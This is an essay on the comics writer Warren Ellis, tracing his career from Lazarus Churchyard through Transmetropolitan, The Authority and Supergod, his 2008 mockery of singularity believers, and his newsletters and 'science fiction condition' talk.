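# Warren Ellis: his career and his writing on technology and the future

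## From British magazines to American superhero comics, 1986 to 2000

Warren Ellis (born 1968) is an English writer of comics, novels and television. His best-known comics are *Transmetropolitan* (1997–2002), about a journalist in a future American city, *The Authority* (1999) and *Planetary* (1999–2009). He was also head writer of Netflix's animated series *Castlevania* (2017–2021). He is not the Warren Ellis who plays violin in the Bad Seeds.

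Unusually for a comics writer, Ellis became someone readers consult about the future, because of the subjects he kept returning to. A critic in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons notes his fondness for people who build technology into themselves, and for technology that then goes "irretrievably wrong". Lalumière (2004), in *Ellis's Wonderlands*, a survey for the magazine Locus, ranked him above every other comics writer in English as a serious thinker about what technology does to consciousness and culture. The reputation has lasted, and Walter (2025), in *The cyberpunk comic that kicked neoliberalism in the nuts*, recommended *Transmetropolitan* as "a stark guide to politics in 2025". Ellis also wrote directly to his readers about these subjects, on email lists and later in newsletters.

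Much of Ellis's fiction draws on transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Many transhumanists hope for mind uploading, which means copying or moving a person's mind into a machine. The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Lalumière credits Ellis with exploring the contradictions in transhumanist thinking. That seems a fair description of his early work, in which characters tend to get the technology before they learn what living with it is like.

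Some publishing terms explain why so many of his stories stop abruptly. In work for hire, a writer works for a company that owns the characters and the finished work. The writer and artist of a creator-owned comic keep the rights to it. An imprint is a named line of books within a publisher. Vertigo was DC Comics' imprint for mature readers, and WildStorm began as a studio at Image Comics before DC bought it. Apart from *Transmetropolitan*, most of what Ellis wrote for American publishers in the 1990s was work for hire. Slant Magazine's *Comics Column 3* quotes him jeering at fans who "emotionally invest" in a "company-owned product" that has to keep appearing no matter who writes and draws it.

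### "Whiplash" and *Lazarus Churchyard*

Ellis's career began in *Adventurer*, a British role-playing game magazine, which ran his strip "Whiplash" throughout 1986. The strip was set in the 1920s and belonged to the Cthulhu mythos, the shared horror setting that grew out of H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In 1990 the comics magazine *Deadline* printed his six-page story "United We Fall", with art by Nigel Dobbyn. A short Judge Dredd story and a one-page Doctor Who piece followed in 1991.

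Ellis's first continuing series came that same year. He and the artist Matt Brooker, who works as D'Israeli, created *Lazarus Churchyard* for *Blast!*, a London magazine that ran the strip in all seven of its issues. Churchyard has taken part in a "plasborging" experiment, in which scientists replaced about eighty per cent of his body with an intelligent, evolving plastic. The plastic breaks down every poison and reacts to any threat in 0.132 of a second, usually by growing blades or spikes, so he effectively cannot die, although he wants to. The stories take place four hundred years after the experiment, when a corporation called Isis-Elek owns the United Kingdom and has renamed it Savoy, and germ warfare has left large parts of the world uninhabitable.

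The transhumanist promise of a body that never fails has come true for one man, and it has ruined him. The plastic works exactly as its makers intended, but it keeps working for centuries after he wants it to stop.

Most readers classed the strip as cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about computer networks, implants and corporate power. Lalumière calls it "angry, deranged cyberpunk". Ellis rejected the label and preferred "decadent SF". When critics applied "decadent" to the literature of the 1890s, it meant roughly exhaustion after excess, which also describes Churchyard, the strip's hero. A typical cyberpunk protagonist is young, ambitious and has a use for the machinery, but Churchyard is an addict who has outlived every use he had for his, in a society that has also gone on too long.

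Ellis also drew on the strip for later books. Feo Amante's *Lazarus Churchyard*, a review of the collected edition, describes the strip as the predecessor of *Transmetropolitan* and *City of Silence*, a story that mixes advanced technology with pagan mysticism in a rotting city. Ellis wrote *City of Silence* for Epic, a Marvel imprint, but Epic closed before the comic came out, and Image published it in 2000.

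### Marvel and President Doom

Ellis started at Marvel in 1994. *Spirits in the Gutters*, a dissertation on the period, places him with Alan Moore and Grant Morrison in the "British Invasion", the British writers who changed American superhero comics. He had little love for the genre when he started. According to the comics site AIPT, he was interested in superheroes as a vehicle for other concerns, and superhero comics were also where a writer could earn money and make a name.

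His first regular title was *Hellstorm: Prince of Lies*, a supernatural series he wrote from issue 12 until Marvel cancelled it after issue 21. His run on *Excalibur*, about a superhero team in Britain, was longer. He also wrote "Worldengine", a four-issue *Thor* story that overhauled both the character and the book, though the changes lasted only until he left. He completed the script for one issue of *Doctor Strange* before leaving over "creative differences".

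Ellis had more freedom on *Doom 2099*, part of a Marvel line set in a future America controlled by giant corporations. Its lead was Doctor Doom, the armoured dictator of Latveria and an old enemy of the Fantastic Four. Ellis dropped the character's sorcery. In a 1995 message preserved on the fan page *Warren Ellis in His Own Words*, he explained that he wanted to write "a piece of political sf" and to bring out Doom's neglected side as a revolutionary.

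The result was "One Nation Under Doom", in which Doom conquers the United States. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. You Don't Read Comics' *Marvel at 80*, a history of the 2099 line, credits the pitch to Ellis. In a May 1995 interview, Ellis recalled asking only to make the book "even more political and apocalyptic", and said the editors rang him a few days later to ask whether Doom could take over America. His account is probably more reliable, because it dates from the time and gives the editors credit he could have claimed.

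The issue guide *One Nation Under Doom* describes the coup. A trained team locks up the computer network around Washington while mercenaries attack from the air. Doom claims the presidency on television and merges all the private police forces into one body, whose first job is to arrest the heads of the corporations. He nationalises their companies and tells the assembled executives that he will kill one of them and that they may choose which. He then starts to put the country right. He has booths with free network access built on every corner, launches machines to clean the environment, and puts corporate profits into public works and education. He also allows citizens to protest peacefully during business hours.

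A 1995 companion special described the system as an "autocratic democracy", with Doom as a one-man executive. According to the bookseller Atomic Avenue, the special's code of conduct essentially required citizens to do whatever President Doom ordered. The special also included an essay on how hard the 2099 writers found it to keep pace with real technology.

This is more than a villain's scheme because the reforms work. The free booths are a real public good, and the corporations had governed worse. But nobody can correct Doom. In issue 31, an executive who turns out to be an alien poisons him with a hallucinogen. Doom then displays the alien's corpse on live television, blames the public for a decade of misery, orders them to pay a tithe and tightens martial law. One of his ministers wonders whether the drug has driven him mad or merely revealed his true character, and Ellis leaves the question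 open.

Doom loses power through the same methods that brought him to it. In issue 33 the corporations cut him off from the network, seize the broadcasts, and present the public with a false Captain America, whom people trust on sight. They then bomb the White House. Ellis had meant the presidency to last until issue 38, but by his account Marvel's marketing department wanted a new crossover and had the storyline cut short. He left the series with issue 39, about a year earlier than he had planned.

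### *Stormwatch* becomes *The Authority*

In July 1996 Ellis took over *Stormwatch*, a WildStorm series about a superhero team that worked for the United Nations from a space station. It had few readers and a new cast, so he could do more or less what he liked. He wrote about the politics that other superhero comics left out. The m0vie blog (2012) finds two convictions throughout the issues, that a world with superhumans could not look like ours and that their presence hurts ordinary people, often physically. In one story the Russian hero Winter finds a building full of people mutated and killed by an airborne agent. In Lalumière's reading, the series came to examine what happens when secret government agencies manufacture their own superhumans.

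The artist Bryan Hitch joined *Stormwatch* during its relaunched second series. He and Ellis created Apollo and the Midnighter, a couple who stand in for Superman and Batman and are on the run from the corrupt organisation that made them. In *On Creating THE AUTHORITY With Bryan Hitch*, Ellis recalls that he happened to learn the comic's sales figures, which he jokingly puts at "negative eight hundred", and rang the office to ask why WildStorm was still paying him. The staff said they liked reading it and would keep publishing it for as long as he wanted to write it. Mortified, he set about designing a version that would make them some money, and built it around what Hitch drew best.

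Before starting *The Authority*, Ellis had to write out the old team. Most of its members died off the page in a crossover with the *Aliens* films, and the United Nations programme shut down. The new series began in May 1999 with a team of seven who answer to no government. Their leader, Jenny Sparks, controls electricity and is the "spirit of the twentieth century". The Engineer has replaced her blood with nine pints of nanotechnology, machines too small to see, from which she can build solid objects.

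Ellis called the style "widescreen comics". *New for Patrons* (krisis, 2023), a short history of the series, describes how it worked. Hitch stacked a few panels, each as wide as the page, and broke them up with single images that filled one page or two. He drew in dense, realistic detail, and with modern computer colouring each panel looked like a frame of film. Ellis cut the dialogue and relied on the pictures to tell the story. Each issue therefore held fewer but much bigger events, such as the burning of Moscow in the opening pages of the first.

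Other artists had used wide panels before, as krisis acknowledges. The claim that later Marvel comics and the first Avengers film all descend from *The Authority* is hard to test over such a long chain of influence, but the first link is solid. In 2002 Hitch drew *The Ultimates*, Marvel's new version of the Avengers, in the same style. Its writer, Mark Millar, had followed Ellis on *The Authority*.

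The change of scale also affected the moral question. Superheroes traditionally stop crimes and leave the world as they found it, but Ellis's team intends to improve it. No Flying No Tights' *The Authority Relentless* (2002), a review of the first collection, describes the team as enforcing change because persuasion has failed. In the second of Ellis's three stories, invaders arrive from a parallel Earth, and the team's shaman, the Doctor, prepares to flood that world's Italy to destroy their base of power. PopMatters' *The Authority Relentless Shiftships I Can Do This* praises the panel in which he steels himself, because it uses a format made for spectacle to show a private moment, the hero accepting his full power. That describes the drawing well, and it also shows that Ellis and Hitch direct the reader's attention to the Doctor's nerve and away from the people in the path of the water.

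In *Warren Ellis e i supereroi*, the Italian critic Simone Rastelli (2015) objects to this, starting from two speeches that Jenny Sparks gives at the end of the first story. In private, she tells the team that the United Nations will now hold a technique for mass-producing human tissue from fragments of DNA, and that its officials will know the Authority knows. She will give them five or ten years to develop it, and then, she says, the world will be a better place. In public, she announces only that she speaks for the Authority and that the people of Earth are not alone. To Rastelli, she sounds like a guardian addressing a ward. The team assigns roles and goals, nothing balances its power, and humanity can only hope for its compassion. He calls it an accident that Sparks and her friends are good.

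Ellis gives an answer of sorts in the comic. First, supervision has already failed, since *Stormwatch* answered to the United Nations and its world still produced the people who made Apollo and the Midnighter. Second, the heroes are good. Rastelli compares them to knights without fear or stain, and notes that their enemies are evil without any inner conflict. The second part is weak because Ellis simply wrote the heroes that way. A reader who accepts that these seven deserve their power has learned nothing about whether anyone else would. Ellis had been tougher on the same point in *Doom 2099*, a cruder comic, where he showed a ruler who also brought real benefits going wrong.

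Lalumière, who enjoyed the book's "unabashed utopian yearnings", would presumably reply that a fantasy about repairing the world doesn't need to set out a system of government. Later writers took up the problem. In 2004 they had the team seize control of the United States, and Ed Brubaker then wrote twelve issues about the team's trouble governing. Ellis had left long before, after issue 12, in which Jenny Sparks dies in the last minutes of 31 December 1999. He had told his editors to hire Millar and the artist Frank Quitely.

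### *Hellblazer* and "Shoot"

In 1999 Ellis also began writing *Hellblazer*, Vertigo's long-running horror series about John Constantine, a cynical, chain-smoking English magician. Williams (2013) recalled in the horror magazine *Fangoria* that Ellis believed periodic reinvention kept the book healthy. After a six-part murder story, "Haunted", Ellis wrote "Shoot" for issue 141, with art by Phil Jimenez and Andy Lanning.

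Its main character is Penny Carnes, a researcher preparing evidence on school shootings for a Senate subcommittee. The only pattern she can find is that Constantine appears in photographs and footage of several cases. He visits her and argues that she is looking for the wrong thing, because no single influence explains the killings. The children, he says, live in a world so bad that they stand and wait for the bullet. On the last page he points to a boy on a surveillance tape who is facing a classmate's gun and mouthing the word "shoot".

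Vertigo's staff thought so highly of the story that they began preparing photocopies for news organisations. In April 1999, two students carried out the massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado. DC's publisher, Paul Levitz, then refused to print "Shoot" as it stood. Vertigo's head, Karen Berger, negotiated with him for about two weeks but could not change his mind. In a later blog post, quoted in The Mary Sue's *Vertigo to Publish Canceled Comic Hellblazer*, Ellis wrote that he had completed the story before Columbine. He had offered DC a choice between publishing it intact and publishing an altered version without his name, but DC did neither.

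Many critics praised the story when it finally appeared, but a contributor to Time's *The Comic Book Club* (2010) found "no real narrative" in it and described Ellis's *Hellblazer* at its best as "journalism disguised as comics". The complaint is partly fair, since Carnes exists mainly for Constantine to correct. Constantine's diagnosis is also a large claim about American children, supported by very little except his own certainty.

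Ellis resigned from *Hellblazer* over the decision. DC published another of his stories, "The Crib", in issue 141 and filled the rest of his run with single-issue stories. According to The Beat's *Forbidden DC to Be Published*, someone told him at the time that Levitz would never release "Shoot" while he ran the company. A poor black-and-white copy appeared online in August 2000, and DC published the story in October 2010, after Levitz had stepped down.

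## Comics about technology, 1997 to 2010

### *Transmetropolitan*

Ellis and the artist Darick Robertson started the monthly series *Transmetropolitan* in July 1997 at Helix, a science fiction imprint that DC had launched in 1996. DC closed Helix in 1998, and *Transmetropolitan*, the only Helix title to survive, moved to DC's Vertigo imprint with issue 13. The series sold poorly at first, but heavily promoted book collections helped build its readership. It ran for sixty issues, ending in September 2002.

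The hero of *Transmetropolitan*, Spider Jerusalem, is a journalist who has spent five years on a mountain avoiding people. He still owes his publisher two books, so he returns to the City, a vast American metropolis of roughly the twenty-third century, and takes a job at its largest newspaper, *The Word*. Lalumière describes him as a hybrid of Hunter S. Thompson, the American reporter who put himself and his drug use at the centre of his stories, and Johnny Nemo, a comics character by Peter Milligan. Jerusalem's flat has a "maker", an appliance that assembles household objects and is high on simulated drugs. When he asks it for a pair of camera glasses, it gives him two lenses that don't match, and he wears them for the rest of the series.

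The opening story concerns the Transients, people who splice alien genes into their bodies to become another species. They have to live in a slum called Angels 8. Their leader, Fred Christ, takes money to start a riot, which gives the police an excuse to clear the district. Spider writes down what he sees as it happens, his editor, Mitchell Royce, publishes the column live across the City, and the public outcry forces the police to withdraw. Officers beat Spider on his way home. The gene treatment works, but changing species has left the Transients even poorer and more unpopular than they were before.

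Christodoulou's interview with Ellis, *The Future is a Storm Front*, lists cryonics, nanotechnology and human enhancement as the transhumanist themes he is known for. Ellis gave nanotechnology and cryonics an issue each in the series' first year.

In issue 7, "Boyfriend Is a Virus", Spider's assistant Channon Yarrow learns that her boyfriend, Ziang, is going to become a foglet, a person whose mind runs on a cloud of tiny machines. Ellis borrowed the word from the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who had proposed swarms of microscopic robots called "utility fog" a few years earlier. Spider takes Channon to meet Tico, an old friend who has already made the change and can build things out of the air. She then watches Ziang lose his body in the transfer.

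Philosophers who argue about mind uploading usually ask whether the uploaded mind would be the same person or only a copy that believes it is. Ellis doesn't spend long on this. Tico is recognisably still Tico, so the reader has little reason to think that Ziang has died. Ziang gets what he wanted, and Channon, who had no say in it, loses him. Ellis is probably joking that Ziang uses advanced nanotechnology to do something as ordinary as leaving his girlfriend.

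Issue 8, "Another Cold Morning", is about Mary, a twentieth-century photojournalist who had her head cryonically frozen when she died, in the hope that later medicine would revive her. Technicians grow her a young body and wake her up, but only because an old contract obliges them to. Her husband had meant to come with her, but he isn't there. The staff send her outside, where the noise and strangeness of the street overwhelm her, and she ends up in a hostel with other revived people who have been through the same thing.

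Ellis assumes that a frozen brain can be repaired and asks why the people of the future would want to bother. Disputes about cryonics tend to concern the medicine, above all whether that repair is possible. But a customer who signs up is also relying on the goodwill of strangers who haven't been born yet, since a contract that makes them do the surgery can't make them glad to see her. Mary photographed events that the City knows only as history, and apart from Spider nobody asks her about them.

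The argument depends on Mary arriving alone and without money. Revival might go perfectly well for someone with a family waiting, or in a city that looked after its newcomers. Ellis is really writing about refugees, and the story holds up when read that way because the City could easily treat its newcomers better. In the next issue, Spider tours reservations where the City keeps outdated civilisations going. Ellis then treated cryonics as comedy in issues 10 to 12, in which Spider's ex-wife has had her head frozen, with instructions to revive her only once he is dead.

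The main plot begins in the second year with a presidential election. Spider at first thinks the challenger, Gary Callahan, is less dangerous than the sitting president, but then learns that Callahan has ties to a hate group and wants power mainly to hurt people. Callahan has his own campaign manager, Vita Severn, murdered after Spider befriends her, and wins by a wide margin anyway. As president, he suppresses Spider's report on a police massacre with a "D-notice", a censorship order, and then gets him fired. Spider keeps publishing through The Hole, a text-only news site. When a huge storm approaches, Callahan leaves the City undefended and uses the chaos to destroy the evidence against himself.

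In Slashdot's *Warren Ellis Answers*, a reader thought Ellis had never doubted the power of the press, and found it odd that a column could stop a riot in the City, where people can barely hold an idea in their heads. That is a good objection to the Angels 8 story but a weaker one to the whole series, because Spider spends most of it losing. His reporting doesn't keep Callahan out of office, and his evidence survives the storm only because Royce kept copies. Callahan falls after the rest of the press joins in and Spider secretly broadcasts him making threats. By then Spider has a degenerative brain disease, caught from "information pollen", a substance that carries data. He appears to be dying until the final page, where Ellis hints that he has recovered and is faking so that people will leave him in peace.

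McBride (2002) interviewed Ellis for the online magazine Mindjack as the series ended. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Ellis said he had tried to get across in the series that "the world can be neither perfect nor doomed" but can be better. He added that the people who decide whether it gets better are those who "show up and raise their voices".

Spider is an awkward example of this, since he has fame and a newspaper behind him when he speaks out. Ellis seems to have seen the problem. In the later issues, Spider interviews children who sell sex at night and sleep in a shelter by day. He also looks for a mentally ill witness on the street, and explains to his assistants why reporters have to seek out people who have no one to speak for them.

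### *Planetary* and *Global Frequency*

Technology is cheap and everywhere in *Transmetropolitan*, but almost nobody knows about the wonders in *Planetary*, which Ellis and the artist John Cassaday began at WildStorm in 1999. Elijah Snow, who is about a hundred years old, joins a private organisation that investigates the secret history of the twentieth century. He and his colleagues Jakita Wagner and the Drummer find pulp-magazine adventurers, giant monsters and a ship that travels between universes. Each discovery stands for a branch of popular fiction. In his original proposal, Ellis asked what would happen if a hundred years of superhero history slowly leaked into a modern superhero world. Allred (2011), in *Sublime Beauty & Horrible Fucking Things*, a dissertation on Ellis, calls his postmodernism "muted". The word suits *Planetary*, in which Ellis borrows from other people's stories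 with obvious affection.

The Four, a murderous version of Marvel's Fantastic Four, keep the wonders secret. In Marvel's comics, the team's leader keeps inventing extraordinary things, yet ordinary people live much as before. Ellis explains this convention as the result of a crime. His Four have spent decades hunting down extraordinary things, including life-saving technology, and keeping them as trophies. Their leader, Randall Dowling, used a concentration camp to experiment on people. In issue 10, the Four kill the figures who would have become this world's Superman, Green Lantern and Wonder Woman.

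Snow defeats the Four and takes their entire database, and Planetary gives the technology to the world without trying to make money from it. In the story, an invention does humanity little good while the wrong people own it, and the remedy is to take it from them and share it. But this requires somebody like Snow, the organisation's secret founder, whom nobody can overrule. He tortures one of the Four, and he switches on a time machine although the Drummer fears it will fix the whole future in place. It doesn't, but readers have to trust Snow as they had to trust the Authority.

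Ellis's illness and Cassaday's other commitments paused the series from 2001 to 2003. The twenty-seventh and last issue appeared in October 2009, three years after the twenty-sixth.

In Ellis's *Ministry of Space* (2001–04), an alternate history drawn by Chris Weston, Britain reaches space first and pays for the programme with gold stolen from Holocaust victims. Lalumière thought "a near-utopia founded on atrocities" a worthy premise but complained that Ellis never made a proper story out of it.

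*Global Frequency* (2002–04) is set in the present. Miranda Zero runs a network of 1,001 specialists who live ordinary lives until a special phone rings, and a young woman called Aleph connects them. Each of the twelve issues has a different artist and a new emergency, often one left behind by a government or an army. In the second issue, the danger is a soldier whom the American military has rebuilt as a cyborg. Ellis explains why surgeons couldn't simply bolt a powerful mechanical arm onto a man. The first heavy lift would tear it out of his shoulder, so they would have to reinforce the shoulder, then the spine, and then everything attached to the spine. By the end, very little of the soldier's original body is left, and he has lost his mind.

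Lalumière describes the network's members as "so intensely specialized they border on the posthuman", but they don't need powers, and some contribute only a skill or a piece of knowledge that nobody else nearby has. This is a much more attractive picture of rescue than seven superhumans in a flying ship, even if Zero still picks the members and keeps the network half secret. Lalumière reviewed the first collection before the series had finished and wondered whether the separate episodes would form one hidden plot, as they had in *Planetary*, but they never did.

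### "Extremis", *Doktor Sleepless* and *Supergod*

Ellis returned to work for hire at Marvel with "Extremis" (2005–06), a six-issue *Iron Man* story with art by Adi Granov. Iron Man is Tony Stark, an industrialist who made his fortune from weapons and wears powered armour. Extremis is an injection that Maya Hansen and Aldrich Killian, scientists at the Texas company FuturePharm, have developed to try to create super-soldiers. It replaces the brain's plan for repairing the body with a new one. The body then reacts as if all of it were a wound, scabbing over completely and regrowing inside the scab to the new design.

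Killian steals a dose and passes it to a domestic terrorist named Mallen, who uses his new body to massacre people at an FBI office. Mallen also nearly kills Stark, whose armour can't respond fast enough, so Stark has Hansen inject him with a modified version. It lets him store the inner layer of the armour in his bones and link his mind directly to phones and satellites. Marvel's film *Iron Man 3* later used parts of the story.

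An upgrade makes the main character of *Lazarus Churchyard* miserable, but Stark is delighted with his. The trouble lies with the people who paid for it. Hansen took military money because she hoped the same research would lead to medical treatments, and Stark justified his weapons work in much the same way. By the end of the story, the research has benefited only a murderer and Stark, a billionaire. Stark works out that Hansen allowed the theft because a demonstration would bring back her funding. He has her arrested, although his own record isn't very different.

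Ellis and the artist Ivan Rodriguez began *Doktor Sleepless* at the small publisher Avatar Press in July 2007. It is set in the city of Heavenside, where "grinders" modify their own bodies with whatever they can get hold of, without the backing of a laboratory or an army. People there send each other messages through their contact lenses and still complain that nobody gave them a jetpack. John Reinhardt, a rich former prodigy who helped found the grinder counterculture, comes back after three years as Doktor Sleepless, a self-described cartoon mad scientist, and takes over the radio. Ellis had already written about body modification in *Mek* (2003), a short series about cyborg enhancements and the cultural rifts they cause. Lalumière found that series too abrupt.

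At first the Doktor seems to want a revolution, but in issue 6 he announces that he means to end the world, because this is "not the future we were promised" and people who can't have that future should have none. He supplies the grinders with the means to fight and releases a bioweapon that makes its victims see angels. Ellis clearly enjoys the Doktor's speeches, and the early ones are persuasive, which makes it uncomfortable to see that someone who believes he is owed a particular future can come to hate the one he got, including the people in it. It is hard to judge how far Ellis meant to take this, because the comic stopped in August 2009 after computer trouble and remains unfinished at thirteen issues.

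The most lasting product of *Doktor Sleepless* may be the word "grinder", which biohackers who put magnets and chips under their own skin call themselves. They probably took the name from the comic, because the dates fit and a website called Grinding had grown out of it by June 2009. However, video game players already used "grinding" for the dull, repeated work of improving a character, so some biohackers may have picked it up from there.

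In *Supergod* (2009–10), also for Avatar and drawn by Garrie Gastonny, a British scientist sits in the ruins of London and explains how the world ended. One government after another tried to create a superhuman protector, partly for military reasons and partly, he thinks, because human beings want something to worship. India's creation, Krishna, is meant to save the country, but he decides that it has too many people and kills most of them. His makers had assumed that he would understand "saving" as they did. Britain's, Morrigan Lugus, consists of three astronauts whom a fungus has fused into one body, and the people around it feel compelled to pray. Unlike Doctor Doom and the Authority, whose aims a human being could argue with, these creatures scarcely notice human beings. Most of humanity dies when they fight one another.

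### The 2008 dispute over the singularity

In June 2008, while *Doktor Sleepless* was still coming out, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity. In his introduction to the issue, *The Singularity* (2008), Glenn Zorpette described machines that build their own successors, with a new generation every few weeks or days, and repeated a popular nickname for the idea, "the rapture of the geeks". The contributors disagreed. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, lists the journalist John Horgan, who thought a conscious computer was a long way off, alongside Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had named the singularity.

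Ellis wasn't among the contributors, so he published his opinion himself. Futurismic's *Singularity season* quotes him advising readers of the essays to replace every "Singularity" with "Flying Spaghetti Monster", a joke god invented in 2005 to mock the teaching of creationism in American schools. Ellis was arguing that the singularity is a religion for people who believe they have outgrown religion. In his view, they want something to come and save them, or even destroy them, and have no evidence that it exists.

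George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist, replied that "Singularity denial" would one day look as "outrageous and irresponsible" as denying that people are warming the climate. He added that environmentalists also have to put up with people calling their convictions religious, and that it is easy to mock those who raise an alarm.

Dvorsky's second point is sound. Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief in superintelligent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and names IEEE Spectrum among the publications that have spread it. If that is right, Ellis correctly identified where the belief came from, but a belief can have religious origins and still be true. The comparison with climate change was less convincing, because climate scientists in 2008 had long records of measurements, whereas the singularity's defenders mostly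 had computing trends they expected to continue. Ellis's complaint about missing evidence was much stronger then than it is now. His method was crude, because anyone who followed it would have had to deface Horgan's sceptical essay along with Vinge's.

Dvorsky had to answer the same charge again after the journalist Erik Sofge wrote in Popular Science that the singularity was a faith. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky debated the question with the novelist Ramez Naam, who took the sceptical side. Dvorsky's two reasons for taking the idea seriously were the "predictive power" of speculative fiction and the real possibility that technology will escape human understanding and control.

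Ellis would reject the first reason. He told The Paris Review that science fiction writers are not predictors of the future and "never were". He said they use speculation to examine the present, and that the nearest they come to prediction is "long-range weather warnings".

This largely explains how Ellis could fill a comic with uploaded minds and still laugh at people who expect to be uploaded. He put foglets in *Transmetropolitan* so that Ziang could leave Channon in a way that no man had left anyone before, not because he thought they were coming. Uploading and revival both work in his stories, but the characters still have to deal with heartbreak or find somewhere to live. He was mocking the hope that a machine will arrive and solve such problems for good. *Supergod*, which he began the following year, mocks the same hope at much greater length.

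The weather warnings are harder to reconcile with the mockery, because a warning is only worth giving if the danger might be real. Dvorsky's second reason, that people could build something they can't control, is a warning of this kind, and Ellis gave the same one in *Supergod*. That left him in a poor position to laugh at people who feared the singularity, though he could fairly laugh at those who looked forward to it.

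## Newsletters, talks, novels and television, 1995 to 2020

### Email lists and message boards

Ellis could answer IEEE Spectrum in 2008 without an editor's invitation because he had been publishing his own opinions online since 1995. That year he started From the Desk of, an email list about the comics industry and his own work. Accounts differ on whether it ended in 1999 or 2001, but it most likely lasted until 2001, when technical problems forced Ellis to shut it down and he began another, Bad Signal. The 1999 date probably comes from the two printed collections, which MyComicShop's *From the Desk of Warren Ellis* lists as covering 1995 to 1998 and 1998 to 1999. Avatar Press started selling those in 2000, so they are poor evidence of when the list closed.

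He also ran his own message board, where he called himself Stalin. According to the comics dealer Dynamic Forces, he banned or gagged some members, favoured others, and turned a small following from *Excalibur* and *Stormwatch* into a very loud one. Dynamic Forces says publishers took a chance on him because these fans talked about him on other sites, in letters pages and in comic shops. This is plausible but probably overstated, since WildStorm kept him on *Stormwatch* because its staff enjoyed reading it, and *Transmetropolitan* sold poorly at first even with those fans' support.

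Bad Signal was more casual. In a description quoted in the bookseller Blackwell's listing for *Warren Ellis' Bad Signal Volume 1*, Ellis says he typed his thoughts into a handheld computer with a wireless modem so that he could "instantly bug four thousand people" from public toilets all over the world. He also used it for news, such as telling subscribers where a *Global Frequency* television series stood after someone leaked its unsold pilot in 2005. The pilot became popular online, but the leak ended the project.

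In November 2007 Ellis opened a new forum, Whitechapel, as a companion to *FreakAngels*, a free webcomic he was making with the artist Paul Duffield. The comic ran in weekly six-page episodes from February 2008 to August 2011, and Avatar also sold it as six books. Readers could discuss each episode on the forum, which soon became Ellis's main home online.

Ellis took the idea for *FreakAngels* from John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which the women of a village give birth to telepathic children. He imagined those children as disaffected young adults. His twelve psychics are 23 years old and live in the Whitechapel district of a flooded London, six years after a disaster they caused. They look after about three hundred survivors in a community with a market, a clinic, watchtowers and home-grown vegetables. Unlike the Authority, who could drown a country and leave, the FreakAngels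 live among the people they harmed and have to keep the water clean.

Few publishers copied the arrangement. In 2012, a year after *FreakAngels* finished, Ellis complained to Christodoulou that people in comics were "still trying to work out what the internet is for".

Bad Signal closed in 2010, and Ellis replaced it in 2012 with Machine Vision, which lasted until he fell out with Mulholland Books, the publisher of his second novel, in 2013. He then started Orbital Operations, a weekly newsletter that had 13,000 subscribers by late 2015. In Comics Beat's *A list of comics creators newsletters*, Ellis admits to having "the business acumen of a manatee". He says he started when email newsletters were new, watched them die when people began to get too much email, and started again when it seemed "a bizarre retrograde thing to do", before the online media began calling newsletters the new thing.

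In *Newsletter Development*, a series of posts on his website from about 2019, Ellis wrote that his newsletter had 21,783 subscribers and cost roughly £200 a month. He thought that a newsletter should really be a letter, and that its author should never forget he is writing to someone. For several years, though, everyone who signed up for his own, including strangers, received an automatic message joking that he now knew where they lived. He had written it late one night and forgotten about it until a friend told him that another woman had found it creepy.

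Ellis also used much of the newsletter to recommend other people's work, a habit he traced to reading *The Daredevils* as a teenager. Alan Moore reviewed small, self-published comics in that Marvel UK magazine. Moore believed that a writer with an audience should direct its attention to people who had none. Ellis discovered the cartoonist Eddie Campbell, who was working in the next town, through Moore's reviews, and he tried to do the same for somebody every week.

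The newsletters' effect on his sales is harder to judge. In *The World on Fire*, a December 2016 conversation with the novelist Robin Sloan, Ellis mentioned a man he had met the night before, who had read his newsletters for ten years and had just paid for one of his stories for the first time.

### The science fiction condition

Ellis's fullest account of how people should think about the future is "How To See The Future", a talk he gave in September 2012 at the Improving Reality conference in Brighton. He was answering people who find the twenty-first century disappointing because they expected jetpacks and cities in space. The people of Heavenside make the same complaint in *Doktor Sleepless*.

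*Manufactured normalcy* (2012), a blog post by an attendee, quotes the main steps of the argument. Ellis took the phrase "manufactured normalcy" from the writer Venkatesh Rao. It means that designers make new things feel familiar, which encourages people to believe the present is dull and never changes. Ellis added an idea from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who said in the 1960s that people look at the present "through a rear-view mirror". McLuhan thought people can't see their environment because it is all around them, and notice it only after another one has replaced it.

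Boing Boing (2012) reprinted a passage from the talk. Ellis asked the audience to imagine Martians living beside Olympus Mons, a mountain so large that its summit disappears over the horizon. Generations of explorers would die on its slopes trying to get within reach of space, but if Rao was right, the Martians would be bored with the mountain within ten years. Ellis then asked whether the audience could imagine belonging to a culture that had been able to go into space and had stopped. By then, nobody had walked on the Moon for almost forty years.

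Ellis's advice was to "Act like you live in the Science Fiction Condition", by which he meant a present that already contains what earlier science fiction imagined. In *Futures?*, a short interview about the disappearance of grand visions of the future, he told Nova that he wasn't sure he had invented the phrase. His examples included satellites that orbit the sun and report to people's phones, and pictures of the lakes on Titan. The simplest was the networked map. He said that anyone in the West with a modest amount of money "will never be lost again", and that somebody from 1984 would have found this completely alien.

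In The Verge's *Warren Ellis on futurism, the New Aesthetic*, an interview from November 2012, the interviewer asked how anyone could follow his advice without just gushing over an iPhone. Ellis suggested spending a few minutes a day looking around and comparing the scene with memories of ten or twenty years earlier. His best example is a missing sound rather than a new device. Every morning except Sunday, British streets used to hum with milk floats, small electric vehicles that delivered milk to the doorstep. Then supermarkets started selling milk cheaply, and most of the deliveries stopped, along with the noise. To Ellis, that silence was as much a sign of living in the future as the absence of horse manure had been to people in the 1950s.

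The milk float illustrates McLuhan's point well, because hardly anybody listened to it until it had gone. It was also electric, and many people in 2012 still thought of electric vehicles as a thing of the future. But the example shows only that the present differs from the past, which people could have said in almost any decade of the last two centuries. Ellis wanted to show that the present is marvellous, and a street without milk deliveries isn't obviously a marvel. For that he needs Titan and the maps, and he qualifies the maps himself with a point about money.

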